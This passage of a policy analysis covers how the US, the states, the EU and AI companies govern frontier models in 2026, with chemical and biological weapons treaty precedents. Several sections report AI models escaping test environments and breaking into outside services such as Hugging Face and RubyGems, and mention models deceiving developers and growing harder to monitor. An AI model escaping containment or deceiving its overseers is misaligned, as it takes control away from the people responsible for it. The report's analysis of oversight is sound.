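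The government has good reasons to keep some of the tests secret. Developers might train models to pass a published test, and attackers could learn which abilities the government fears most. But Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the order classified only the tests and the threshold, and that observers had expected to see the rest. A White House official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

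The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, including a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists the exemptions officials claimed for the framework. One protects classified information, so the government has apparently classified at least part of the framework since the summer. A foreign government that wanted to know how the United States tests its own models would have to rely on what U.S. officials told it.

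### Restrictions on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

Anthropic itself imposed the first restriction on Mythos. In April it gave the model only to selected organizations, for finding and repairing weaknesses in their software. On June 9 it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

The government then intervened, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. Its paper *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says that the administration applied export controls to Mythos and Fable, which took them off the market for weeks, and that OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. The paper doesn't give the dates or the export rule. The Center favors stronger regulation and calls the administration's approach a "secret, de facto licensing system". Conner (2026) describes it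 similarly in *The Many Open Questions*, but he leads the Center's technology policy work, so this is not independent confirmation. The claims are plausible, but it would be unwise to rely on the details.

If the account is right, the two restrictions had very different legal bases. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a license before certain technology leaves the country or reaches foreigners inside it. The department can impose this requirement on a single company by letter, without publishing a rule, as it did with Nvidia's advanced chips in 2022. Such a restriction could take effect quickly, with almost no public visibility.

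It is harder to see how an export control would take a model away from American customers. Anthropic may have withdrawn the models from everyone because it could not reliably separate American users from foreign ones. The law is also unsettled, because the Commerce Department has traditionally not treated access to a cloud service as an export. A company might win a court challenge to such a restriction, but a restriction that lasts a few weeks would probably end before a judge ruled.

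The release of GPT-5.6, by contrast, depended on OpenAI's consent. It is hard to know how freely OpenAI gave it. The company had seen the government blacklist a competitor four months earlier, and the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) described the June order as voluntary in form but with mandatory implications. Such pressure can work well on a company that sells to the government and expects to need its goodwill, but it would probably work less well on a developer with no federal contracts.

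### State laws

States have passed the only binding American laws written specifically for frontier developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. The law also protects employees who report dangers. Developers must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation.

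New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has the same revenue threshold and similar duties, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state has already opened registration for developers, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026).

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027. It resembles the other two laws but is the first state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits matter for risk-reduction agreements because an independent evaluator, an outside organization that tests a developer's models or checks its safety practices, could give other governments evidence that does not come from the developer.

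The fines are too small to deter a large developer. At its October run rate, OpenAI takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. Embarrassment is probably a stronger incentive, because a company that breaks its own published plan gives journalists and plaintiffs' lawyers something definite to cite.

The reporting duties are also narrower than they sound. In California, a loss of control over a model generally counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A separate provision covers models that deceive their developers in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's July break-ins injured nobody, so the company could argue that it had no duty to report them. A government that promised to warn others of serious AI incidents would need a broader definition.

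Neither California nor New York can stop a release under these laws, and no state can make a treaty. The federal government might also override the state laws. The Justice Department has joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms, and a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily block certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

### Proposals in Congress

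*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three major federal proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The proposals would not override stronger state laws, and none had passed by early December 2026.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least demanding bill because its revised version sets no binding federal safety standards. The government could block a model, but developers would know less in advance about what they had to do. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. That would let the United States promise another country that no such model would go on sale without passing certain tests.

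The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside the companies, where they could examine models long before release. Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, including break-ins like those in July. It is the only one of the three reported to let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. An American president would need a power like that to sign the "speed limit" Amodei proposed. But most of the act's measures would not start for 18 months.

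### Informal methods and binding law

The main argument for informal methods is speed. The administration produced its framework within two months of the order, while Illinois developers will not face audits until about 18 months after the governor signed the law. A regulator that needed 18 months to start work would have missed both Anthropic's announcement of Mythos and its public release of a comparable model about two months later.

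Informal methods are also easier to adjust. The NSA can change its threshold whenever a new danger appears, while California's lawmakers tied theirs to computing power, so it may miss a dangerous model trained more efficiently. And a voluntary program can begin before anyone knows which tests work, whereas a bad statute may last for years.

| Method | Can it stop a release? | What can outsiders see? | Who can end it? |
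|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary framework | Only with the developer's consent | The order, but not the framework | The president, or a developer that leaves |
| Export controls | Perhaps, at least for foreign users | Very little, if imposed by letter | The Commerce Department |
| California and New York laws | No | Published safety plans | The state legislature or Congress |
| The three federal proposals | Yes | The law itself, though some tests might stay secret | Congress |

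Informal methods are easy to change, which is also their greatest weakness. In a 2023 executive order, President Biden used the Defense Production Act to require developers to report the safety tests of their most powerful models. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. A foreign government would have to assume that the 2026 framework could end just as quickly.

Voluntary cooperation from companies may be enough for a modest agreement between governments. For example, two governments could agree to warn each other about serious incidents, and the US government could ask five companies to report them without waiting for Congress to act. If one company refused, the agreement could continue with less information. But a single refusal could defeat a promise to keep dangerous models off the market, so only a statute could make that promise dependable. Voluntary testing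 can help prepare for such a promise by giving officials experience with the models.

A good statute could keep much of the flexibility. Congress could require developers to submit models for testing, authorize the government to block their release, and let an agency set and revise the technical thresholds. The tests could stay classified while the law, the list of covered developers and the number of blocked releases were public. Smaller developers would then know whether the rules applied to them, and other countries could at least see that the United States had bound its own companies.

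Such a law is unlikely to pass soon. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Democrats will then control both houses and may be more willing to pass one, but Trump has said he does not want to put the brakes on AI. If he vetoed a bill, overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each house, including many Republican votes.

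## Company pledges to governments and the EU code of practice

Without a federal law, governments that want limits on AI have to ask the companies for promises. Since 2023, the leading American developers have made promises to the White House, to the hosts of a summit in Seoul, and to the European Union (EU) under a code of practice. Only the EU code is backed by law.

### The White House commitments

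Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first voluntary commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. xAI did not sign.

The White House's September text, *Voluntary AI Commitments*, contains eight promises. The most important is red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm so that the developer can fix its weaknesses. Testers would check, among other things, whether a model could help someone build a weapon, break into computers or copy itself. The companies also promised to work toward sharing information about dangers with each other and governments, to protect the weights of unreleased models, to reward outsiders who report flaws, and to publish reports on what their models can and cannot do. The other promises are to label AI-generated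 sound and images, to research risks to society, and to use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

The text does not require a company to hold back a model that does badly in these tests. In the September version, promises about particular models apply only to those "more powerful than the current most advanced model" that the company has produced. Read literally, this would allow a company to release a model slightly weaker than its best, but with a dangerous new ability, without testing it.

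The companies say they intend the commitments to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" come into force. The text does not specify which country's regulations count. The EU and several U.S. states now regulate some of the same issues, so a company could argue that part of its promise has expired, and no one has the authority to rule on that argument. President Trump's revocation of the 2023 executive order on AI did not affect the commitments because they were not part of it.

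### What the companies could show

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no items and scored all 16 companies on each. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every item, and the whole team settled disagreements.

OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple came last with 13%, and the average was 53%. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body.

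Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. The paper also gives 22.9%, which cannot be right because 11 companies scored zero and the other five each met at most two of the three items. Only Anthropic disclosed a program to detect insider threats. The next lowest average was 34%, for rewarding people who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, because they had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Weak weight security and limited information sharing are worrying because a risk-reduction agreement would depend heavily on secure weights and on information reaching the government.

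The highest average was 92%, for labeling AI-generated media. This figure is inflated because half the companies made no audio or image models and met most of the items without doing anything. The eight companies that did make them still averaged 84%.

A low score means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept its commitments. The company may still have kept them, since only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company may also have good reason not to describe how it protects its model weights. A high score does not prove that a measure works. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

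Public documents also cannot show whether the promises changed anything. The companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, and those that signed in September scored 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the commitments usefully described what leading developers were doing but did not necessarily make AI safer.

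### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) at a summit hosted by the UK and South Korea in May 2024. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Zhipu, a Chinese developer, alongside firms from South Korea and the Middle East. By early 2025, 20 companies had joined, including Nvidia, according to Longterm Wiki.

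Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds beyond which a risk was intolerable. Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit* reports the boldest promise, which was not to develop or deploy a model whose risks the company could not adequately reduce. This goes well beyond the White House commitments, because keeping it could mean abandoning a product. But each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them.

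There was already reason to doubt that companies would keep such pledges. At the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, four major developers had agreed to let the UK government test models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute pre-release access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

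Twelve of the 20 companies had published frameworks by the end of 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, graded all twelve against 65 criteria taken from practice in other hazardous industries. The scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best parts of every framework would have scored 52%. Most of the companies did not put a number on the risk they would accept or state which abilities would make them pause development. Without this information, an outsider can hardly tell whether a company has broken the promise to stop.

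The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules on AI, graded companies more broadly that month. Anthropic and OpenAI got the best grade, a C+, while Zhipu and DeepSeek got a D. These grades depend on how the reviewers weighed different practices, and a stricter or more lenient group could have moved them all. In a less formal assessment in October 2026, the EU's Scientific Panel of independent experts similarly warned that leading developers were investing in ever more powerful models with inadequate security and safety practices, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The panel also feared that many incidents were going unreported.

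### The Chinese companies' pledge

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed safety commitments of their own. China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which has close ties to a research institute under the industry ministry, organized the pledge. The companies promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about how their models work and study the dangers of advanced AI.

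These promises overlap a great deal with those American companies made to the White House, which suggests that developers in both countries could accept a common list of basic practices. But the Chinese pledge has no equivalent of the Seoul promise to stop. Zhipu did make that promise in Seoul, but no Chinese company was among the twelve with published frameworks.

The Chinese government relies on the pledge less than the US government relied on the American one. Since 2023, Chinese law has required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering many generative AI services to the public. Those rules deal largely with political content and social stability, so the pledge adds most where it covers severe technical risks.

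### How the EU code works

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever the companies are based. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks. Developers of the most advanced ones must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. These duties took effect on August 2, 2025.

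Independent experts wrote a code of practice to explain what the Act's duties mean in practice. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must obey the Act whether or not they sign. A company that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following the code, which reduces paperwork and legal uncertainty, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that does not sign must prove compliance another way.

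The code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all developers of general-purpose models, while the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to those whose models carry systemic risk. Its signatories agree to evaluate models throughout their life, including after launch. They also accept deadlines for reporting incidents, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

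By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole code, including Amazon, IBM, Microsoft and Europe's Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticized the rest as harmful to innovation. Meta refused to sign any of it, and its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

| Developer | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | EU code |
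|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed in full |
| Google | Signed | Signed | Signed in full |
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Signed in full |
| Meta | Signed | Signed | Refused |
| xAI | Did not sign | Signed | Safety chapter only |
| Zhipu | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign |

Meta signed both of the pledges that no law enforced and refused the one that regulators would use to judge it. This fits the suspicion that companies sign most readily when signing requires little of them. Meta's refusal matters much less than a refusal in Seoul would have, because Meta still has to obey the Act. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed either, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, but the same law covers any general-purpose model they offer in Europe.

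### The Commission's powers and first requests

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (European Office of Cyprus, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*), but this delay probably matters little for frontier developers because they replace their models so often.

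The work falls to the AI Office, part of the Commission. Its unit for evaluating models had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). On August 24 the office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their additional duties. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. These may help it more than the requests do, because employees can report what their company leaves out.

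More than 30 companies received the August requests, and the evaluation unit had roughly as many members. The office asked how they protected their models, whether they let outsiders test them and how they monitored them after release. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the security questions included whether companies ran their models in environments the models could not escape.

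In October the Commission sent further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. The Commission asked how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU and what the companies changed afterward (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

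On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them in December or January. The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). By December 6, it had neither announced a formal investigation nor found that either company broke the law.

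### Whether the AI Act covers testing

The Commission may not have the power to punish these break-ins, because they happened during tests. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market or into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such work. He doubted that an agent's escape from a test could count as the company putting it into service.

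An unnamed Commission official replied that the EU would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the European market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU. Bot Mutiny reports both views and the Commission's comparison of an escaped model to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison is a good argument for having such a rule, but it does not show that the Act contains one.

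The Commission also maintains that a developer's duties run from the start of a model's large pretraining run until the model is retired. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes this position and several experts who find the law less clear. One of them, Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, points out that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a company puts something on the market. The two views conflict over a research model that never leaves the company, but they are compatible for a model that the company later sells, since regulators could examine afterward how it was developed.

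The Commission could also argue that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, as *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny* explains. But the Act uses that phrase for planned, officially approved trials with human participants, which does not describe an escape. A more promising argument, made by Andrš (2026) in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, is that a model can fall under the Act without being sold. This argument is strongest when a company relies on a model internally to provide services to customers, and would be harder to apply to a model that the company was only testing.

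OpenAI would have difficulty claiming the exemption for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face break-in, if that model was already on sale in Europe at the time. OpenAI could still object that the break-in happened before August 2, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines.

The outcome matters well beyond these two companies because recursive self-improvement would happen mostly inside AI companies, with models that customers might never see. If the exemption covers everything before release, the strictest AI law that applies to American developers would not cover the activity that worries Anthropic most.

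### What makes a promise enforceable

The main differences between these pledges are how precisely they define a duty, who checks it and what happens if a company fails.

| Pledge | Clearest duty | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | Publish reports on major new models | No assigned body | None |
| Seoul, 2024 | Publish a safety framework by February 2025 | No assigned body | None |
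| Chinese companies, 2024 | Set up safety teams and red-team models | No independent body | None |
| EU code and AI Act | Assess risks and report serious incidents on time | The AI Office | Fines and loss of market access |

Outsiders can hold a company to a published commitment even when the government does not. Wang and colleagues could score the White House commitments because they are public, but nobody outside the participating companies can do the same for the federal testing framework, which is unpublished. A public promise may also have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a safety promise that a company never meant to keep could count as deception. In October the agency demanded that OpenAI and Anthropic hand over documents about safety incidents, according to Bot Mutiny, which cites Axios. It is not known whether the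 inquiry covers broken promises.

Precise duties make it easier to tell whether a company has complied. Even after Wang and colleagues had reduced the White House text to yes-or-no items, their two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of 480 judgments, largely because the wording was so vague. It is much easier to check whether a company filed an incident report. In May 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report that the AI Act required. The White House commitments ask companies only to "work toward" sharing information, so the same failure to report would not clearly have broken them.

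Someone also has to check whether companies keep their commitments. The UK's AI Safety Institute could do little when developers did not provide the access they had promised, while the EU's AI Office could reject OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary documents and demand more. But the office still depends heavily on what companies report about themselves. Uuk describes a letter to European leaders in which several nonprofits and researchers asked the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about computing power and test results. Without that capacity, a company could comply on paper while still doing something dangerous.

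The Act bases fines on turnover in the previous financial year, which greatly weakens them for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. A fine imposed in 2026 would be limited to about $138 million, based on Anthropic's 2025 revenue. At its October run rate, the company takes in that much about every 15 hours. A fine imposed in 2027 could be several times larger, because it would be based on 2026 revenue.

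Losing the European market would hurt a company far more than a fine. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin calls market restrictions one of the Act's strongest tools, but warns that a company could shut down the offending model and move on to another. He would rather regulators prevented the next incident, for instance by restricting a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the problem. That would be a much better response to the summer's break-ins than a fine, if the Act covers testing.

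The Act also shows that a foreign government can impose duties on American developers without a promise from Washington. The EU can do this because the companies want European customers. China has much less leverage over OpenAI and Anthropic, which do not offer their services there. The EU's leverage also has limits. A company can keep a product out of Europe, as Meta did with a model in 2024, and President Trump has threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considers unfair to American firms.

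### The case for voluntary commitments

Supporters of voluntary commitments argue that they are quick and prepare the way for law. They were quick in the United States, where the White House had promises from seven leading companies in July 2023, two years before the EU's duties for general-purpose models applied and three years before the Commission could enforce them. Companies can also try different methods before lawmakers choose one, and follow the same practices in countries with very different legal systems.

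The claim about law also has considerable support. The White House text describes the commitments as a step toward a "legal and policy regime". The safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul became a central part of the EU code and then a legal duty in California. Lawmakers could copy something that several companies had already shown to be practical. At the federal level, however, more than three years of commitments have not led to a law. Voluntary promises may have made a federal law seem less urgent, although the change of administration in 2025 probably better explains why there isn't one.

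The commitments have done much worse as a substitute for law. All 16 companies that signed the White House commitments reported their models' capabilities, which also helps advertise the models. Far fewer gave public evidence of measures that cost money or exposed them to criticism, such as protecting model weights or inviting outsiders to find flaws. A government could probably rely on a pledge for something companies already want to do, but it would need a way to check that they had done anything expensive.

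Of these pledges, the promise to stop requires companies to give up the most. Anthropic made that promise in Seoul. It also had a stricter commitment of its own to pause, which it dropped in February 2026. It faced no penalty, and none of the governments at the summit had a procedure for objecting. OpenAI likewise set the terms of its own pauses. Another government would have little reason to rely on a promise that the company can interpret, suspend or withdraw by itself.

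## Industry in the chemical and biological weapons negotiations

A company can withdraw a voluntary promise, but it must follow a law that its government passed to carry out a treaty, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). International inspectors have visited commercial chemical plants under the CWC since 1997, and the American chemical industry helped design the system. Governments tried to negotiate a similar system for biological weapons. The American drug industry objected to many of the proposed inspections, and the talks collapsed in 2001 when the US government rejected the whole draft.

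### How the chemical treaty reaches a private plant

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and has 193 member states (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international body in The Hague, checks that members comply. The treaty has to cover private companies because many chemicals are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. Some ingredients of medicines, pesticides and fire retardants are also ingredients of weapons.

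The ban covers any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, but routine inspections depend on three lists, called schedules, and on the quantity a plant handles. Senator Joe Biden gave the US forecasts below at an April 1997 hearing, recorded in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997). Most of the inspection thresholds come from *Thresholds*, published by NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty. Quantities are per year, in metric tons unless stated otherwise.

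| List | Chemicals covered | A plant must report above | Routine inspections above | US facilities expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Weapons and direct precursors with little or no commercial use | 100 grams in most cases | All reported plants | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Direct precursors with limited commercial use | 1 ton for most | 10 tons for most | Fewer than 35 |
| Schedule 3 | Indirect precursors with wide commercial use | 30 tons | 200 tons | About 100 |
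| Unlisted | Other organic chemicals | 200 tons, or 30 for some | 200 tons | Up to 1,800 |

The thresholds exclude most businesses from the treaty's requirements. Companies that use only Schedule 3 or unlisted chemicals, such as soap makers, are exempt, as are oil refineries, explosives makers and plastics manufacturers. Fred Webber, president of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, testified that only about 200 American facilities would have to both file reports and accept inspections.

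Each member needs an implementing law and a national authority, the government office that deals with the OPCW. The American law is the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*. The State Department is the national authority, and the Commerce Department handles most of the work with companies. If a company refuses to admit inspectors, the government must get a warrant. A company that violates the inspection rules faces a civil penalty of up to $25,000, and each further day counts as a separate violation.

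The Act also shifts some of the risk of harm by inspectors from companies to the US government. Companies can sue the government for damages, even when a member of an international team caused the harm, and Congress listed factors for courts to consider when valuing lost trade secrets.

Other governments had reasons to complain about the American law. Any member of the treaty can request a "challenge inspection" of a site where it suspects cheating, but the Act lets the United States refuse one on national security grounds (*US Congress Finally Approves CWC Implementation Measures*, Disarmament Diplomacy, 1998). This has mattered little, because no state requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years.

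The delay in passing the law also held up inspections of American plants. The treaty took effect in April 1997, but the Commerce Department did not issue its detailed rules until December 1999 (Federal Register, 1999). American companies had not filed their reports, so most of their plants could not receive routine inspections. According to the Acronym Institute, European countries had to take close to 60% of the world's industry inspections and protested. A government that ratifies an agreement without an implementing law can leave its own companies outside the system while their foreign competitors comply.

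### One plant, step by step

Suppose a plant in Texas uses 40 metric tons of thiodiglycol a year. The chemical is found in inks and dyes and is also a precursor of mustard gas. It is on Schedule 2, with a reporting threshold of one metric ton and an inspection threshold of ten.

The company first sends a declaration to the Commerce Department. Under the treaty's rules, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the declaration must include the plant's owner, exact location, main activities and production capacity, and whether the plant makes, processes or consumes the chemical. The US government then passes the information to the OPCW.

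Because 40 tons is above the inspection threshold, the plant must have its first inspection within a year of the declaration, according to NACWC's *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms*. The OPCW gives the US government at least 48 hours' notice, and the visit normally lasts no more than four days. Inspectors, accompanied by American officials, check that the declaration is accurate and look for signs of banned activity, such as the production of Schedule 1 chemicals.

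The company can protect its secrets through "managed access", in which the inspectors and their hosts negotiate what the inspectors may see. *Strengthening the BWC* (Tucker, 1998) describes managers turning off computers, locking up documents and covering sensitive equipment with cloth. In return, the hosts must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' questions in another way. If the Texas plant covered a reactor, for instance, it might show purchase and shipping records that accounted for all 40 tons. The United States and the OPCW can also sign a facility agreement, which sets the rules for inspecting that site. The company helps prepare the agreement and may attend the negotiations.

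A plant using five tons would have to file the declaration but would not face routine inspections, and one using half a ton would have no duties. The company deals mainly with its own government, under American law, and does not have to sign the treaty.

### Why chemical companies supported the treaty

The chemical industry was involved early in the negotiations. In 1978 the US delegation invited the Chemical Manufacturers Association to advise it, and trade associations in Australia, Western Europe and Japan advised their own governments. Tucker writes that this built trust on both sides over several years. According to Webber, the companies began with many of the same worries as the treaty's later critics, and their top priority was protecting confidential information. They helped write the rules on inspections and record-keeping, then tested them in repeated trials.

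The treaty's opponents also cited trial inspections. The National Center for Public Policy Research's *The Case Against the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) argued that government-sponsored trials showed how companies could lose business secrets. Both sides may have had a point, since a trial that exposes a leak also lets negotiators fix it before the rules become final.

By 1997 industry support for the Chemical Weapons Convention was broad. The association's members accounted for more than 90% of the country's capacity to make basic chemicals, according to FAS's *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*. The day before the hearing, the association's board signed a letter urging the Senate to ratify the treaty. The signatories included executives of Dow, DuPont, Monsanto and Exxon's chemical business.

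The companies said ratifying was the right thing to do, but they also had commercial reasons to support it. They did not make chemical weapons, so the treaty would not take away a product. The United States already had, by their account, the strictest controls on exports of weapons ingredients, and the treaty would make foreign competitors follow similar standards. Staying out would also have been costly, because from April 2000 members had to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside the treaty, according to the Federal Register's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*. The American industry exported more than $60 billion worth of chemicals a year, though only a small part was on Schedule 2. The US government had itself pressed for trade penalties on outsiders, which gave its own industry a reason to want ratification.

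Critics suspected the large companies' motives, much as critics of AI companies do now. Former Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld argued that big companies cope well with regulation, and that this hinders smaller competitors. Senator Jesse Helms, who chaired the committee, pointed out that the association had only 191 members, while the treaty would affect at least 3,000 businesses. Webber replied that a third of his members had annual sales below $100 million. A separate association of mostly small chemical makers also supported the treaty. The high thresholds are probably the best answer to Rumsfeld, because most small companies had to fill in only a short form, if anything.

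On April 24, 1997, the Senate voted 74 to 26 to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention, five days before it took effect. Tucker calls the industry's endorsement crucial. That is plausible, since opponents said the treaty would hurt American business and the companies that faced most of the inspections disagreed. But three presidents had also backed the treaty. Reagan proposed it, George H. W. Bush signed it, and Clinton asked the Senate to approve it.

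### The talks on a biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. Wasil and colleagues recount that the Soviet Union joined it and secretly ran a weapons program until defectors exposed it. In January 1995 member states began negotiating a protocol, an added agreement for checking compliance. The drafts combined declarations by each country, visits to declared sites, challenge inspections and investigations of suspicious disease outbreaks.

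Biological weapons programs are much harder to detect through inspections than chemical ones. An army needs tons of mustard gas or sarin, while Tucker estimates that a few kilograms of dried anthrax bacteria would be enough for an effective weapon. A 50-liter fermentor could produce a deadly arsenal in weeks. Companies use the same kinds of equipment to make vaccines, antibiotics, beer and yogurt, and drug companies grow dangerous microbes for legitimate reasons. Inspectors would often have to judge what a plant was for, because they could not tell from its equipment.

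The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the main trade association for American drug companies, endorsed the BWC's goals in 1996 but wanted strict limits on inspections. It accepted only challenge inspections based on an alleged violation, and only if three-quarters of the protocol's governing council voted for one. It also wanted the inspected company to have the final say on which information was confidential.

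PhRMA and the main biotechnology association both supported ratification of the CWC, so PhRMA did not oppose all inspections. It argued that drug companies had far more valuable secrets than makers of commodity chemicals. Tucker reports one estimate that the DNA sequences in the engineered microbe that produces human insulin were worth more than $1 billion. A false accusation of making biological weapons could also ruin a drug company's reputation. Russian officials had toured a Pfizer plant in Indiana in 1994 under a separate agreement, and the State Department's poor handling of the visit made companies warier.

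The US government did little to win the industry's support. For three years its agencies could not agree on a position. The Defense, Energy and Commerce departments wanted less intrusive inspections, as PhRMA did, while the staff of the National Security Council wanted stronger ones. They reached a compromise in January 1998 without consulting PhRMA. It ruled out random visits and required a majority vote for a challenge inspection, but it included mandatory "clarification visits" to resolve doubts about a country's declarations. When a paper on such visits later circulated in Geneva, the heads of PhRMA and two other industry associations opposed it in a joint letter to senior officials, according to Seachrist. Tucker warned that the government's poor relationship with the industry could prevent the Senate from ratifying a protocol.

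The two sides still had room to compromise. In 2000 PhRMA and FAS published a joint paper on protecting confidential information during visits. Some years later the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, brought together more than a dozen senior scientists and managers from the industry, who drew up detailed plans for trial inspections. The chemical industry had done similar work before the chemical weapons treaty was finished, but the biological talks had failed by the time the CSIS group did its work.

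### The rejection in July 2001

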